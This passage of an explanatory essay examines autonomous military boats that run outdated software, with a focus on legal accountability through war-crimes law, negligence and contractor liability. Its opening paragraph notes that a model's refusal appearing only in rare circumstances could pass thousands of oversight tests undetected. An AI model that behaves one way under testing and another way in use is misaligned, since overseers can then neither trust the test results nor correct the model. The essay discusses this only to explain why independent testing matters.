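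Overseers of weapon updates need to know whether testing can find a restriction in a new model. If the model openly refuses a type of task, a few hundred test requests should reveal it. A refusal that appears only in rare circumstances could go undetected through thousands of tests, whether or not the developer intended it. Overseers therefore have reason to test every supplier's new versions independently, but only weak reason to single out the supplier that announced its restrictions.

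### Who answers for a death under the wrong version

Suppose a commander hears in a briefing that version 12 of the boats' software no longer confuses rescue boats with attack craft. The commander sends out 20 boats ten days after the update's release. By the figures above, about seven still run version 11, and one of them mistakes a rescue boat for an attack craft and sinks it.

Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. But someone can be formally responsible for an attack while having little real control over it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a commander's briefing described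 a different software version from the one the weapon was running, the commander approved the attack without the most important information.

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which an honest mistake about a version number lacks. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the needless destruction of northern Norway, because it judged his decision on the situation as it had appeared to him. A commander who reasonably believed that every boat had version 12 would have a similar defence. Command responsibility doesn't cover such a case well either, because it holds commanders to account for crimes by their subordinates, and a boat can't commit a crime.

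Negligence is a more realistic charge. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, which includes carelessly failing to perform one's duties. The result would depend heavily on the records. If the commander's screen showed "version 12 released", the fault may lie with whoever designed a display that confused release with installation. If it showed "version 12 confirmed on 13 of 20 boats", the commander knew of the risk and has to justify launching. A technician who marked all 20 boats as updated without checking may also be at fault.

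Boats are normally in contact when they leave harbour, so a programme can prevent many mismatches between the software on board and the version in the briefing. The mission order could name the fingerprint of the approved software, and a boat with a different one wouldn't arm unless a named officer overrode the check. Updates during a patrol need their own rule, because a boat could install a newer version than the one in the briefing. The boat could hold the update until the commander accepts it, but this might delay a fix for a dangerous fault.

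A company that supplied defective software could be sued, but American law gives military contractors a defense. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A company that sent out a version nobody in government had approved would struggle to meet the first condition.

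Deaths in combat are even harder to bring to court. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which used the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives of some of the victims sued the government and companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. For the people on the rescue boat, a similar payment may be more likely than a verdict on who let the vessel sail with version 11.
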